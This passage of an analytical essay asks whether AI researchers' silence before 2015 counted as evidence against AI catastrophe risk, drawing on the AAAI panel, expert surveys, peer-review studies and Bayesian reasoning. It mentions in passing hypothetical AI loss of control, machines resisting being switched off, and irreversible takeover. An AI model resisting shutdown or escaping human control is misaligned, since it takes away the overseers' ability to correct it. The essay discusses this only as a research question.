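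Chalmers's critics could argue in a philosophy journal, and people who wanted to build general-purpose AI could argue at their own small conferences. Two of these conferences were held as a pair in Oxford in December 2012, one about building such systems and the other about their impacts and risks. Of the 111 people who took part, seven came only for the one about risks. Someone with a new argument could find readers, but couldn't count on a mainstream AI researcher feeling obliged to answer it.

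### The AAAI panel

The best evidence that someone owned the question is the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures of 2008–09. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft commissioned it as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading professional society, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the chairs. They included Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Margaret Boden, and Oren Etzioni, who had written about safe software agents in 1994. It would have been hard to find a better group to ask what AI researchers thought in 2009.

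The members talked by email and phone for several months, then met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. AAAI dates the meeting to February 21–22, 2009, though a later account says it lasted three days. AAAI names 19 people in the group photograph. The members had divided into three groups. Only one dealt with long-term outcomes and loss of control. Another looked at nearer problems such as privacy and criminal uses of AI, and the third looked at ethics and law.

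Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The panel still agreed that research on how to understand and verify the behavior of complex systems would be valuable. Some members wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion properly, and expected this would also help people judge how likely one was. The panel recommended telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, and sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists".

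The chairs didn't include the rationale. Their passage on long-term outcomes is fewer than 500 words long and gives no probabilities and no argument against any particular step in Good's reasoning. Elsewhere they mention that AI scientists found the field's progress somewhat disappointing, which may have been a large part of the rationale. They also presented the panel's task as assessing the fears of lay people, futurists and science-fiction authors, an odd description of a worry that Turing and Wiener had shared.

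In July 2009 several panel members presented highlights at a conference in Pasadena, in a session scheduled for one hour (IJCAI, 2009). The chairs' report, dated August, was an interim one, and they said the final report had "not yet been issued". The final report doesn't seem to have appeared. A 2012 book on the singularity reprinted the interim report under the same title, *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012).

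About five years after the panel, Selman, one of its two chairs, recalled in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. He said a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work.

Horvitz persuaded Stanford University to host a hundred-year study of AI. In his framing memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), he listed questions the study might take up. On loss of control, he asked whether such "dystopic outcomes" were possible, how they might arise, and what research would help people understand them. He didn't sound alarmed. He thought studies might calm people by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible, though he evidently didn't think his own panel had already shown this.

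The panel's skepticism still deserves some weight, because its members knew far more than most outsiders about what AI programs could do and had months to think. It's also reasonable to change your mind when the evidence changes. But their lack of concern seems to have depended on progress staying slow, and an outsider couldn't learn from the report what would happen if it sped up.

### A poll of guesses

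In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI researchers, sending a short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom, 2016). They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and asked when it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They also asked people to assume that it would exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

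| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean chance of a bad or extremely bad effect | Mean chance of an extremely bad effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 35% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 36% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 19% | 6% |
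| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 31% | 18% |

An average of 8% for existential catastrophe, from some of the most-cited people in the field, is startling beside the 2009 panel's "low likelihood". It is also fragile. With 29 replies, three people who answered 80% would be enough to produce that average even if the other 26 had all answered zero. (Müller and Bostrom give medians for the dates but only means for the effects.)

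The overall figures are even less informative, because 115 of the 170 replies came from people at conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted. Many at the larger of these events wanted to build general AI, so they presumably thought it was possible. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Most people didn't reply, so Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them for a response and got three more answers. These didn't suggest that non-respondents expected AI later, but three answers are too few to show much.

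The answers clearly depend on whom you ask. At a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of those who voted said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. In the later poll, which asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, only 4% chose "never". The questions differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

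On average, the respondents rated their own expertise on the survey's questions at 5.85 out of 9. Müller and Bostrom say they wanted to gauge perceptions rather than obtain well-founded predictions. That fairly describes their results, since polling a field's members can show what they would guess but can't make those guesses the product of research.

### Attention arrives in 2014 and 2015

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk warned publicly about AI around the same time. Many people took these warnings to mean that dangerous machines were about to arrive. Two advocates of safety research tried to correct this in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to, but thought making it safe would probably take several decades of work.

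In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought together AI researchers and people worried about long-term risks. It also published an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and thousands of people signed it, including many AI researchers. Musk gave the institute $10 million, and that summer it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. For the first time, university researchers with no connection to MIRI or FHI could apply for substantial funding for this kind of work.

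The letter asked for research on how to get the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls", so even someone who thought extinction was a ridiculous idea could sign it. The letter is good evidence that the topic had become respectable, but much weaker evidence that the signatories thought a catastrophe was likely.

Writers on both sides then began citing eminent people. *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes Andrew Ng, who said that most people he talked to didn't think they were on the path to sentience and consciousness. Scott Alexander replied with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a list of prestigious researchers who had spoken strongly about superintelligence or its dangers. Ng's remark was probably accurate, but it doesn't address the arguments of Wiener or Omohundro, which don't require a machine to be conscious. If there had been an established literature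 on the question, a critic would have known which claim to attack.

### The dispute of 2016

Horvitz's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, in September 2016. The report's 17-member panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and added that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon and probably not even possible.

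The panel's assignment was to consider how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030, in eight areas such as transportation and healthcare. Whether AI might cause a catastrophe in 2050 was outside that assignment, and "probably not even possible" was a large claim to make in passing. The panel's verdict also wasn't fully independent of the first one. Five of the panel's 17 members had sat on the AAAI panel, as had four of the seven members of the committee that oversaw the study. Both groups wanted senior AI researchers, so the overlap isn't sinister, but it does mean that the two reports should count for less than two separate inquiries would.

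One of the five was Oren Etzioni, by then head of the Allen Institute for AI. In the same month he published an article in *MIT Technology Review* headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He based it on a poll of AAAI fellows, whom the society honors for sustained contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent 193 fellows a single question in March 2016, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

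Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he counted 92.5% of the fellows on his side. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell). They pointed out that the poll hadn't asked about a threat to humanity, and that Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was worried. They added that Etzioni could equally well have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable, and that over half of the most-cited authors who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or more.

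Dafoe and Russell were right about what the poll measured, but Etzioni's sample was better in some ways. The fellows were all distinguished AI researchers, 41% of them replied, and nobody had recruited them at a conference on general AI. A quarter of those who replied thought superintelligence would never happen, which is relevant if the feared catastrophe depends on it.

In his response, Etzioni apologized for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that everyone agreed on the need to assess AI risk using data, and that time would tell on the rest. Although the question was already famous in 2016, the data consisted of two small polls, and only one included a question about danger.

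### Discussed, occasionally judged, but not owned

Before 2015, AI catastrophe had been studied far more than the blood capacity of menstrual discs, but far less than nicotine. An outsider who kept asking would have found a couple of dozen worried people, a few philosophers, and a panel of excellent researchers who had thought about it for part of a year before returning to their usual work, but no equivalent of the tobacco researchers.

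Even people inside the field could get this wrong. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an AI researcher recalls knowing the arguments before 2012 and assuming that other researchers must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, the researcher concluded that the main reasons were cultural and historical. This is the recollection of one person who had come to think the danger was real, so it may be a little unfair to the colleagues. But it suggests that a question can seem to have an owner when each person assumes that someone else has done the checking.

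The verdict applies only to those years. By 2016, more than 50 organizations had AI safety programs and were spending perhaps $6.6 million in total. Governments and companies later set up much larger programs.

New evidence could also overturn the finding that no expert community owned the question in the earlier period. Somebody might find a confidential government or company study, or a body of work in a field such as military command and control that dealt with machines able to outwit their operators. Evidence that a researcher's reputation suffered for getting the question wrong would also help. The most useful discovery would be the AAAI panel's emails from 2008 and 2009. If they contain a careful argument that people would keep control even if AI advanced quickly, the experts had done the work but not published it.

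## Why disciplines pass over speculative, cross-disciplinary and long-range questions

Hardly anyone was responsible for the question of AI catastrophe before 2015, and what we can infer from that depends on the reason. If researchers stayed away because the topic would have hurt their careers, they'd have done so whether or not the danger was real, so their absence is little evidence either way. But if they looked at the arguments and found nothing solid, that's a reason to doubt the arguments. People who already believe a neglected idea tend to prefer the career explanation, so we should check how much evidence supports it.

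### Counting papers on dung beetles

Nick Bostrom once published a chart of the number of academic papers on various topics in a large database. The database had far more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction. The comparison memorably shows that academics neglected extinction, but it can't show much else.

The count depends on the search term. A search for "human extinction" would probably miss I. J. Good's paper on the intelligence explosion, along with most papers about nuclear war or asteroids. Dung beetles are also easy to study. A student can set traps in a field, count what falls in, and have a publishable result by the end of the year. So the chart reflects both how much researchers care about a topic and how easily they can get a paper out of it. To separate the two, we need studies of how researchers choose topics and how reviewers treat the results.

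### How grant reviewers treat unusual ideas

University researchers depend on grants, and other researchers usually judge the applications. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) came close to running an experiment on how reviewers treat unusual ideas. An American medical school let them redesign a grant competition on endocrine diseases. They recruited 142 researchers to review 150 short proposals, randomly assigning 15 to each. Reviewers and applicants didn't know each other's names.

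To measure novelty, a librarian tagged every proposal with standard medical keywords. Boudreau and colleagues then calculated what share of the keyword pairs had never appeared together in published research. On a 10-point scale, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel ones, after adjusting for factors such as topic and the applicant's publications. The penalty fell mostly on the most novel fifth. Among fairly conventional proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

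This is weaker evidence than the word "randomized" suggests. Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, but they couldn't randomize how novel each proposal was. The 2.7-point penalty therefore comes from statistical adjustment, using the 689 reviews for which they had enough background on the applicant. Without adjustment, the penalty was only 0.25 points, which could easily be due to chance. They report that adding controls generally made the penalty larger, and they take this as a sign that they hadn't overlooked some flaw in the novel proposals. But they acknowledge that they can't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

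In the part of the study that Boudreau and colleagues randomized, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The gap between the closest and the most distant proposals was about a point. If reviewers were simply promoting their own fields, we'd expect them to score the closer proposals higher. The researchers think specialists notice more flaws. On that finding alone, a proposal in nobody's specialty should get higher scores than most.

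Larger studies of real grants suggest that reviewers may mind risk more than novelty. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, looked at 103,164 cycles of the standard grant that supports American biomedical laboratories. When a cycle ends, the scientist can compete for a renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth:

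| Measure of risk | Gap in renewal rate |
|---|---|
| Research that disrupted earlier work | 11.1 points lower |
| Extreme results, good or bad | 9.5 points lower |
| Moving away from one's own past work | 6.9 points lower |
| Studying something unlike one's colleagues | 4.0 points lower |

Novelty, however, went with *more* renewals. A project can be new without being likely to fail, and reviewers seem happy to pay for those.

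Azoulay and Greenblatt judged a project's risk by what its earlier grant had produced, so a project that failed could count as risky and also lose its renewal because it had failed. They also saw only projects that had already won a grant, so they may have underestimated how much reviewers dislike risk.

Individual scientists aren't all timid. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, in *Choose Your Moments*, found that scientists typically prefer to fund projects that divide the reviewers, and that those who know the subject best have the strongest preference. An agency that just averages the reviewers' scores misses this disagreement, because a proposal that one reviewer loves and another hates can get the same average as one that both find acceptable. *Choose Your Moments* estimates that accounting for the scientists' preference would change about ten percent of funding decisions.

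Journals don't seem to share the bias against novelty. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) covers about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, including the rejected ones. It counts a manuscript as novel if its references combine journals that are rarely cited together. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth.

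Reviewers welcome in a finished paper what they mark down in a proposal. One explanation Teplitskiy and colleagues discuss is that a finished paper has results, which can persuade a skeptical reader. A paper about human extinction can't include the result that would persuade a skeptic, so even when it is finished, its reviewers are still being asked to take a chance on an idea.

### Slow rewards and safe topics

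Even a researcher who gets an unusual idea published may wait a long time for credit. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, followed about 1.06 million papers from 2001 for 14 years. They measured novelty by unusual combinations of journals in a paper's references, and only 11% of papers had a combination that nobody had used before. The most novel papers had 40% higher odds of ending up in the top 1% of their field by citations, but in the first three years they were less likely than ordinary papers to be there. Moderately novel papers needed at least nine years to pull ahead.

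A young academic who is up for a job after three years would therefore look worse for having done the more original work. Novel papers also tended to become famous in other people's fields rather than their own, which doesn't help much when the hiring committee comes from your own field. (Wang and colleagues also found novel papers in less prestigious journals, which sits awkwardly beside the high acceptance rates that Teplitskiy and colleagues found. They could only study papers that somebody had published, and the two groups measured novelty slightly differently.)

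Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, used 6.4 million biomedical abstracts to examine whether researchers respond by choosing safe topics. They recorded a link between two chemicals whenever both appeared in the same article. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links repeated ones already in the literature. The number of unexplored links grew from 22 times the number of known ones to 188 times, but the share of research devoted to new links hardly changed.

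Foster and colleagues then asked whether new links were worth the risk. Articles that only repeated known links earned an average of 8.38 citations, and articles with at least one new link between known chemicals earned 11.00. A scientist who cares only about expected citations should be indifferent between the two kinds of project when

(chance the new project succeeds) × 11.00 = (chance the safe project succeeds) × 8.38

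which means that the new project has to succeed about 76% as often as the safe one. If safe projects work out 80% of the time, new ones need to work out 61% of the time. Foster and colleagues think the real success rate is probably lower than that, so playing safe pays. This step is a judgment, because failed projects leave no abstracts to count.

Researchers also risk losing impact when they change subjects. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that the further researchers move from their previous work, the less impact their new papers tend to have. The pattern holds across fields and career stages, and it held during the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers had an obvious reason to switch. An AI researcher who moved from computer vision to the long-term dangers of AI in 2012 would have had good reason to expect their new papers to have less impact.

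Caution can spread through a field even if no individual chooses it or becomes more cautious. For example, a field might start with half its new laboratories doing safe work and half doing risky work. The safe ones publish steadily, so more of their students get jobs and start laboratories, where they teach the habits they learned. After a few generations, most of the field is doing safe work.

Some researchers also prefer other questions. Hyams (2022), in *Global catastrophic risk and the drivers of scientist attitudes towards policy*, reports interviews with leading AI and biotechnology researchers, many of whom highly value interesting research about the physical world for its own sake. Such a researcher might never have considered studying AI catastrophe, even if offered a well-paid university job to do it.

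AI tools may now be pushing science further toward established topics. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a January 2026 study in which James Evans and colleagues examined 41 million papers. They found that authors who wrote with AI published more than three times as many articles, but that the tools favored well-tried fields over new ideas. Ambitious people may have adopted AI sooner, which would explain some of the extra articles.

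### Questions that need several departments

AI catastrophe also had the disadvantage of spanning computer science, economics and philosophy. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, examined all 18,476 proposals submitted to an Australian program for basic research over five years. Applicants had to pick from 1,238 field codes and say what percentage of the project belonged to each. The three biologists scored the proposals with a formula for measuring biodiversity. A project split evenly between biology and art scores higher than one split between biochemistry and genetics, just as a forest scores higher if its species are only distantly related.

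The score *D* runs from 0 for a single field to 1 for the widest possible mixture. Their fitted equation for the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403*D*))

A proposal in one field had about a 20% chance of being funded, compared with 15% for one with the widest mixture of fields. The drop appeared in nearly every field. The panels may have lacked reviewers who understood all the parts of a mixed proposal. Bromham and colleagues also acknowledge that the mixed proposals may have been worse, since researchers from different fields need time to learn each other's language.

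More recent evidence makes this penalty look avoidable. In *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025) studied 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 journals and separated papers *about* several fields from papers that *drew on* several fields in their references. A one-standard-deviation increase in the mix of fields in a paper's topic lowered the acceptance rate by 1.2 percentage points, while the same increase in its references raised it by 0.9. Papers with a mixed topic did no worse if their references were equally mixed, and journals that described themselves as interdisciplinary didn't penalize either kind. Birkbeck's *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding* describes a study of the seven UK research councils in which people who worked across fields did better at winning grants. Someone combining computer science with philosophy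 had a real chance of publication, provided they knew both literatures and chose their journal well.

All these penalties are too small to explain why hardly anyone was working on AI safety in 2014. A drop in the funding rate from 20% to 15% would still leave plenty of funded projects if enough people applied. Most of the neglect must have happened earlier, when people decided what to propose, and data on submitted proposals don't cover those decisions.

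Fear of reviewers may affect those decisions. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a rapid funding program, in which 78% said they would change their research significantly if grant agencies didn't constrain them. Some wanted to test hypotheses that others thought unlikely to succeed. But the survey shows only that many scientists would like to do different research, not that any of them would choose to study extinction.

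### Undone science and creative science

Sociologists such as David Hess and Scott Frickel use the term *undone science* for research that activists or other outside groups think is needed but that nobody has funded or carried out. In a typical case, people who live beside a chemical plant want to know what they are breathing, but the company doesn't want to find out and the regulator measures something else. Such gaps reflect the interests of the governments, companies and senior academics who decide what research to fund.

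AI catastrophe partly fits the description, because the agencies and companies that funded AI research mostly wanted AI that worked better. But the people beside the plant can point to a smokestack and perhaps to sick children, which give researchers something obvious to measure and some reason to worry. Calling research undone also assumes that it was worth doing, and astrologers could say the same of research on astrology.

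The philosopher Adrian Currie thinks the problem is more fundamental than who funds research. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, Currie argues that contemporary science gives researchers little incentive to be creative, which a successful science of existential risk would require. In a later chapter, Currie explains that ordinary scientific standards, which promote productivity and competition, are poorly suited to studying these risks because they involve unprecedented events and great uncertainty. Currie recommends a field that draws on many disciplines, tolerates several approaches, and takes opportunities as they arise.

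If Currie is right, a discipline could pass over an important risk even though its standards are excellent for everything else it does. But those standards also keep out bad work. A field that relaxes them for unprecedented events will admit more mistakes, on the subjects where mistakes take longest to correct. Currie's argument is a good reason to want a different kind of field, but it doesn't justify trusting an idea just because the existing fields had no place for it.

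### Seven desk rejections

The economist Jakub Growiec ran into several of these obstacles at once. He had spent most of his career on the theory of economic growth, and then wrote a paper with Klaus Prettner called "The Economics of p(doom)". The term "p(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. They presented the paper at several conferences, and Growiec says people were interested and nobody raised a serious objection.

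Seven journals then rejected the paper without sending it to reviewers. One was *Futures*, whose stated subject is the interdisciplinary study of futures. Its editors wrote that the results were of potential interest but the topic was outside the journal's scope.

An eighth submission finally reached two referees, who recommended rejection. Both complained that the probabilities of doom lacked evidence. One also found the definitions of AI alignment and corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it) too abstract and saw no practical way to implement them. The same referee thought the assumption that an AI takeover could never be reversed was too absolute.

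Growiec replied in a 2025 post that such probabilities are bound to be subjective, because measuring them would require a sample of past human extinctions. He added that his main argument didn't depend on a particular number. In most of the scenarios he and Prettner examined, even a very small chance of extinction justified spending more to prevent it.

He blamed the rejections partly on economists' preference for data. AI changes so quickly that by the time a careful study of one system is published, people are already using the next. He also suspected that extinction frightens editors, and that they see no benefit in publishing a correct prediction of it because nobody would survive to give them credit.

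His story is good evidence that papers on the subject were still hard to publish in 2025, but it's one author's account of his own rejections, and journals reject most papers on every subject. If each journal desk-rejects 80% of submissions and decides independently, an average paper has a 21% chance of seven desk rejections in a row. At 50%, the chance is below 1%. These rates are invented, and a paper sent to journals too ambitious for it would do worse. Reviews are also noisy. In the medical school competition, differences between proposals accounted for only 26% of the variation in scores.

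Others have had more success. Growiec mentions a volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research and an article by the Stanford economist Chad Jones in a leading journal, though he thinks Jones's reputation helped. A reader replied that he had published about ten papers on transformative AI after many rejections, and that papers on surviving a nuclear winter were even harder to publish. If that's typical, editors may be wary of catastrophes in general, including those that existing weapons could cause.

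### Were the editors right?

The referees may have judged the paper correctly. Growiec's reply about the probabilities is fair, because an argument of the form "even if the chance is tiny" doesn't need a precise estimate. But such an argument rests mostly on how bad extinction would be, so an editor who wanted to know whether AI is dangerous would learn little from it. The objection about irreversible takeovers also had merit, since a disaster that people can undo does much less harm than one they can't. It would still be a mistake to read the rejections as judgments about the danger itself, because neither referee seems to have argued that AI is safe.

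The studies of grants are consistent with the same explanation. Azoulay and Greenblatt acknowledge that risky projects may deserve extra scrutiny, partly because scientists may be overconfident about their own work, but they suspect that the penalty is too large. When reviewers renewed a risky grant, later patents cited its publications more often than those from safer grants, which suggests that reviewers held the risky ones to a higher standard. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a few great successes can raise an average. To find the standard that reviewers applied, we'd need to compare the grants that were only just renewed.

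So reviewers are probably too cautious, though nobody has measured well by how much. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's account of incentives, but the studies mostly concern biomedicine and the physical sciences. None shows that AI researchers who dismissed the idea of a catastrophe did so for the sake of their careers.

### Good reasons to leave a question alone

Even a researcher with a secure job and no fear of reviewers might sensibly have avoided studying AI catastrophe in 2012. The machines that might cause one didn't exist, so there was nothing to experiment on. There were also no past cases to collect and no agreed method for reasoning about the goals of a mind much more capable than ours. Two people could argue for five years about whether such a machine would resist being switched off, and their supervisor might still not be able to tell whether either had got closer to the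 truth. Whatever the motives of Michie's group in 1972, it was reasonable to wait until there was something to study.

These reasons don't excuse all the neglect. Researchers can check whether an argument is valid without data, and philosophers have kept publishing on free will for centuries. Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion drew many replies, and AI researchers could have examined Omohundro's argument about self-protection in the same way.

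Where a question is neglected because nobody has a method for studying it, the neglect is almost no evidence about whether the danger is real, since a true claim can be just as hard to study as a false one. The lack of a method should still worry an outsider who hopes to do better than the experts, because the outsider doesn't know how to make progress either. An outsider with private money does have an advantage where the obstacle is careers, because they can ignore reviewers and wait ten years for recognition.

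## Whether expert silence is evidence against the claim

Our reader in 2012 might still suspect that if AI were that dangerous, some of the thousands of people working on it would have said so. Researchers do avoid risky topics, but that doesn't fully answer the suspicion, because we might expect even people with careers to protect to mention that their work could kill everybody.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

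People often reject a claim because they would expect to have heard about it if it were true, and they're usually right. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg worked out when this is safe, partly in the chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* illustrates his account with two invented cases. Victoria, who works in Manhattan, overhears a co-worker say that Canada has declared war on the United States. None of the big newspapers has reported it, so she doesn't believe it, and she's right. Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the 1980s, overhears that the police keep pulling over Black drivers for no good reason. He doesn't believe it either, because he hasn't seen it in the *Detroit Free Press*. But it's true, and racial injustice has kept the news from reaching him.

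Goldberg lists five conditions that together make such a belief reliable:

1. Some source tends to report on matters of this kind.
2. The source reliably uncovers and publicizes them.
3. It has had enough time to do so.
4. You haven't come across a report.
5. You would have come across one if the source had published it.

Victoria and Jim have both heard nothing, but Jim, unlike Victoria, reads a newspaper that doesn't reliably find and print stories like this one. He can't tell that from the silence.

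Most of these conditions failed for AI catastrophe in 2012. No established group had the job of reporting on it, and AI researchers had little reason to look for the danger or speak up about it. They may not have had enough time either, since it's hard to say how long people should need to discover a danger from machines that don't exist yet. A report might not have reached an ordinary reader, given that even people who cared intensely about the subject missed the AAAI panel's report. The only condition that clearly held was silence, and only if we ignore Wiener, Good and the others who had warned people.

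*Social Epistemic Warrant?* (Levy 2026) extends Goldberg's idea from news to arguments. A layperson who finds a video attacking climate science can't judge it, but can reason that if the objection were any good, experts would have dealt with it by now. This reasoning works if experts would have addressed a worthwhile objection, they would have changed their minds if it was good enough, and news of the change would have reached the public. Levy thinks such news does reach the public when it concerns the broad outlines of beliefs central to public policy. News of small corrections or changes on obscure topics may not. For example, if volcanologists moved the date of the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini by nine hundred years, most of us would never find out.

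Levy's reasoning starts with experts whom we already have grounds to trust on the question. In 2012 there were no such experts on whether AI might cause human extinction, although a consensus among AI researchers that their work might do so would certainly have made the news. Levy also concedes that a person who wrongly dismisses a good objection this way may feel just as justified as one who rightly dismisses a bad one, so finding out which has happened requires examining the experts.

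People worried about AI make the same inference in reverse when they say that nobody has refuted their arguments. Someone also has to look for a refutation and have a reason to publish it. An AI researcher who saw a fatal flaw in the case for catastrophe in 2012 would have gained little by writing it up. There may not be one case to refute. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that they can find no standard argument to respond to and no single text that unites the AI safety community. They aren't neutral, since they published this on the website of their company, Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Still, if an argument has no agreed version, it's hard to know what experts' failure to answer it means.

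### How far silence should move you

Absence of evidence can be evidence of absence, despite the popular slogan. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit* gives the example of waiting half an hour for a bus that is supposed to come every ten minutes. The wait is some evidence that no bus is coming. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that such reasoning can be legitimate, and that the textbook examples of it as a fallacy are weak arguments rather than unsound ones. So we need to know how strong the evidence from a particular silence is.

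Bayes's rule gives the answer:

P(danger | silence) = P(silence | danger) × P(danger) / P(silence)

P(danger | silence) is the probability that the danger is real, given that the field has stayed silent. The denominator, P(silence), is the probability that the danger is real and the field is silent, plus the probability that the danger is not real and the field is silent.

Suppose you start at 10%, and a responsible expert community has studied the question. It would stay silent only 5% of the time if the danger were real, and 95% of the time if it weren't. (The other 5% are false alarms.) These numbers are invented, but they are plausible for a field that does its job. Then silence gives

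(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.006

so your 10% falls to about 0.6%, and you can stop worrying about most things at that level.

Now suppose nobody is looking. Someone working on another problem might still stumble on a real danger and persuade the field to warn people, so say that the field would stay silent 70% of the time if the danger were real. The other figure stays at 95%:

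(0.70 × 0.10) / (0.70 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.076

The probability falls only to about 7.6%. The experts have said exactly as much in both cases, namely nothing.

The strength of silence as evidence depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of silence if the danger is real divided by its probability if the danger isn't. This ratio is 0.05/0.95, or about one in nineteen, in the field that studied the question, and 0.70/0.95, or about three-quarters, when nobody is looking.

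Goldberg's conditions help explain why silence is so often weak evidence. Before you can hear a warning, someone has to look for the danger, notice it, speak up, and be heard outside their own circle. If each step succeeds 80% of the time when the earlier ones have, you will hear a warning about a real danger only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Silence then lowers a 10% probability of danger to about 6.5%. To justify the 5% figure in the first calculation, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time. A field can therefore be fairly good at all four steps and its silence can still tell you little.

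Silence can be very weak evidence even when a warning would be strong evidence. With nobody looking, a warning was six times as likely if the danger was real (30% against 5%). If warnings were ten times rarer (3% against 0.5%), hearing one would be just as strong evidence as before, but not hearing one would lower the probability of danger only from 10% to 9.8%.

Computer scientists, economists and philosophers were all silent, but their silences probably weren't independent. If each group assumed that another was checking, the three silences had the same cause, and we shouldn't count them three times. If they were independent, and no one in any of the three fields was looking, the probability would fall from 10% to about 4.3%. We shouldn't count silence at all if we chose the original 10% partly because experts seemed unconcerned.

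How much expert silence counts against a claim depends on probabilities that nobody can look up. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, suggests reading the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" as a claim that absence typically isn't *objective* evidence, because the probabilities needed to interpret it aren't objective. An engineer can test how often a smoke alarm misses a fire, but nobody has tested how often AI researchers miss a real danger from AI. Two reasonable people could estimate that rate at 40% and 80%, but an estimate of 5% would be reasonable only with evidence that someone competent had looked hard for the danger.

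### A quick look

Experts can also be silent because they looked briefly and saw nothing worth writing up. How much we can learn from this silence depends on what a quick look can reveal. An engineer who walks across a bridge will notice a missing support, but not a crack inside a beam. If the argument for AI catastrophe contained an obvious mistake, an AI researcher could have found it quickly, but a subtler mistake or a subtle danger might have taken months to find.

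Suppose that quick looks would have led to a public warning half the time if the danger were real. The field would stay silent 50% of the time if the danger were real and 95% of the time if it weren't, so its silence would lower our 10% estimate to about 5.5%. That's a real reduction, but much smaller than the one we'd get from a proper study.

Usually we can't tell from outside whether anyone took even a quick look. A researcher who found the argument silly had no reason to publish, and one who found it worrying may have kept quiet, so neither left a trace. (The AAAI panel did leave a trace, but it published its verdict without the reasons.) If you think there's a one-in-five chance that competent people studied the question properly, and otherwise nobody looked, you can average the two silence rates:

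0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 70% = 57%

This takes 10% down to about 6%.

Asking experts would be better than interpreting their silence. An outsider could ask ten AI researchers whether they have read the argument and which step they think fails. If most have read it and independently name the same step, that is much stronger evidence than their silence, and the outsider should study that step. If they each name a different step, or turn out to have been thinking about robots becoming conscious instead, their lack of concern is much weaker evidence.

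### Tyler Cowen asks for a model

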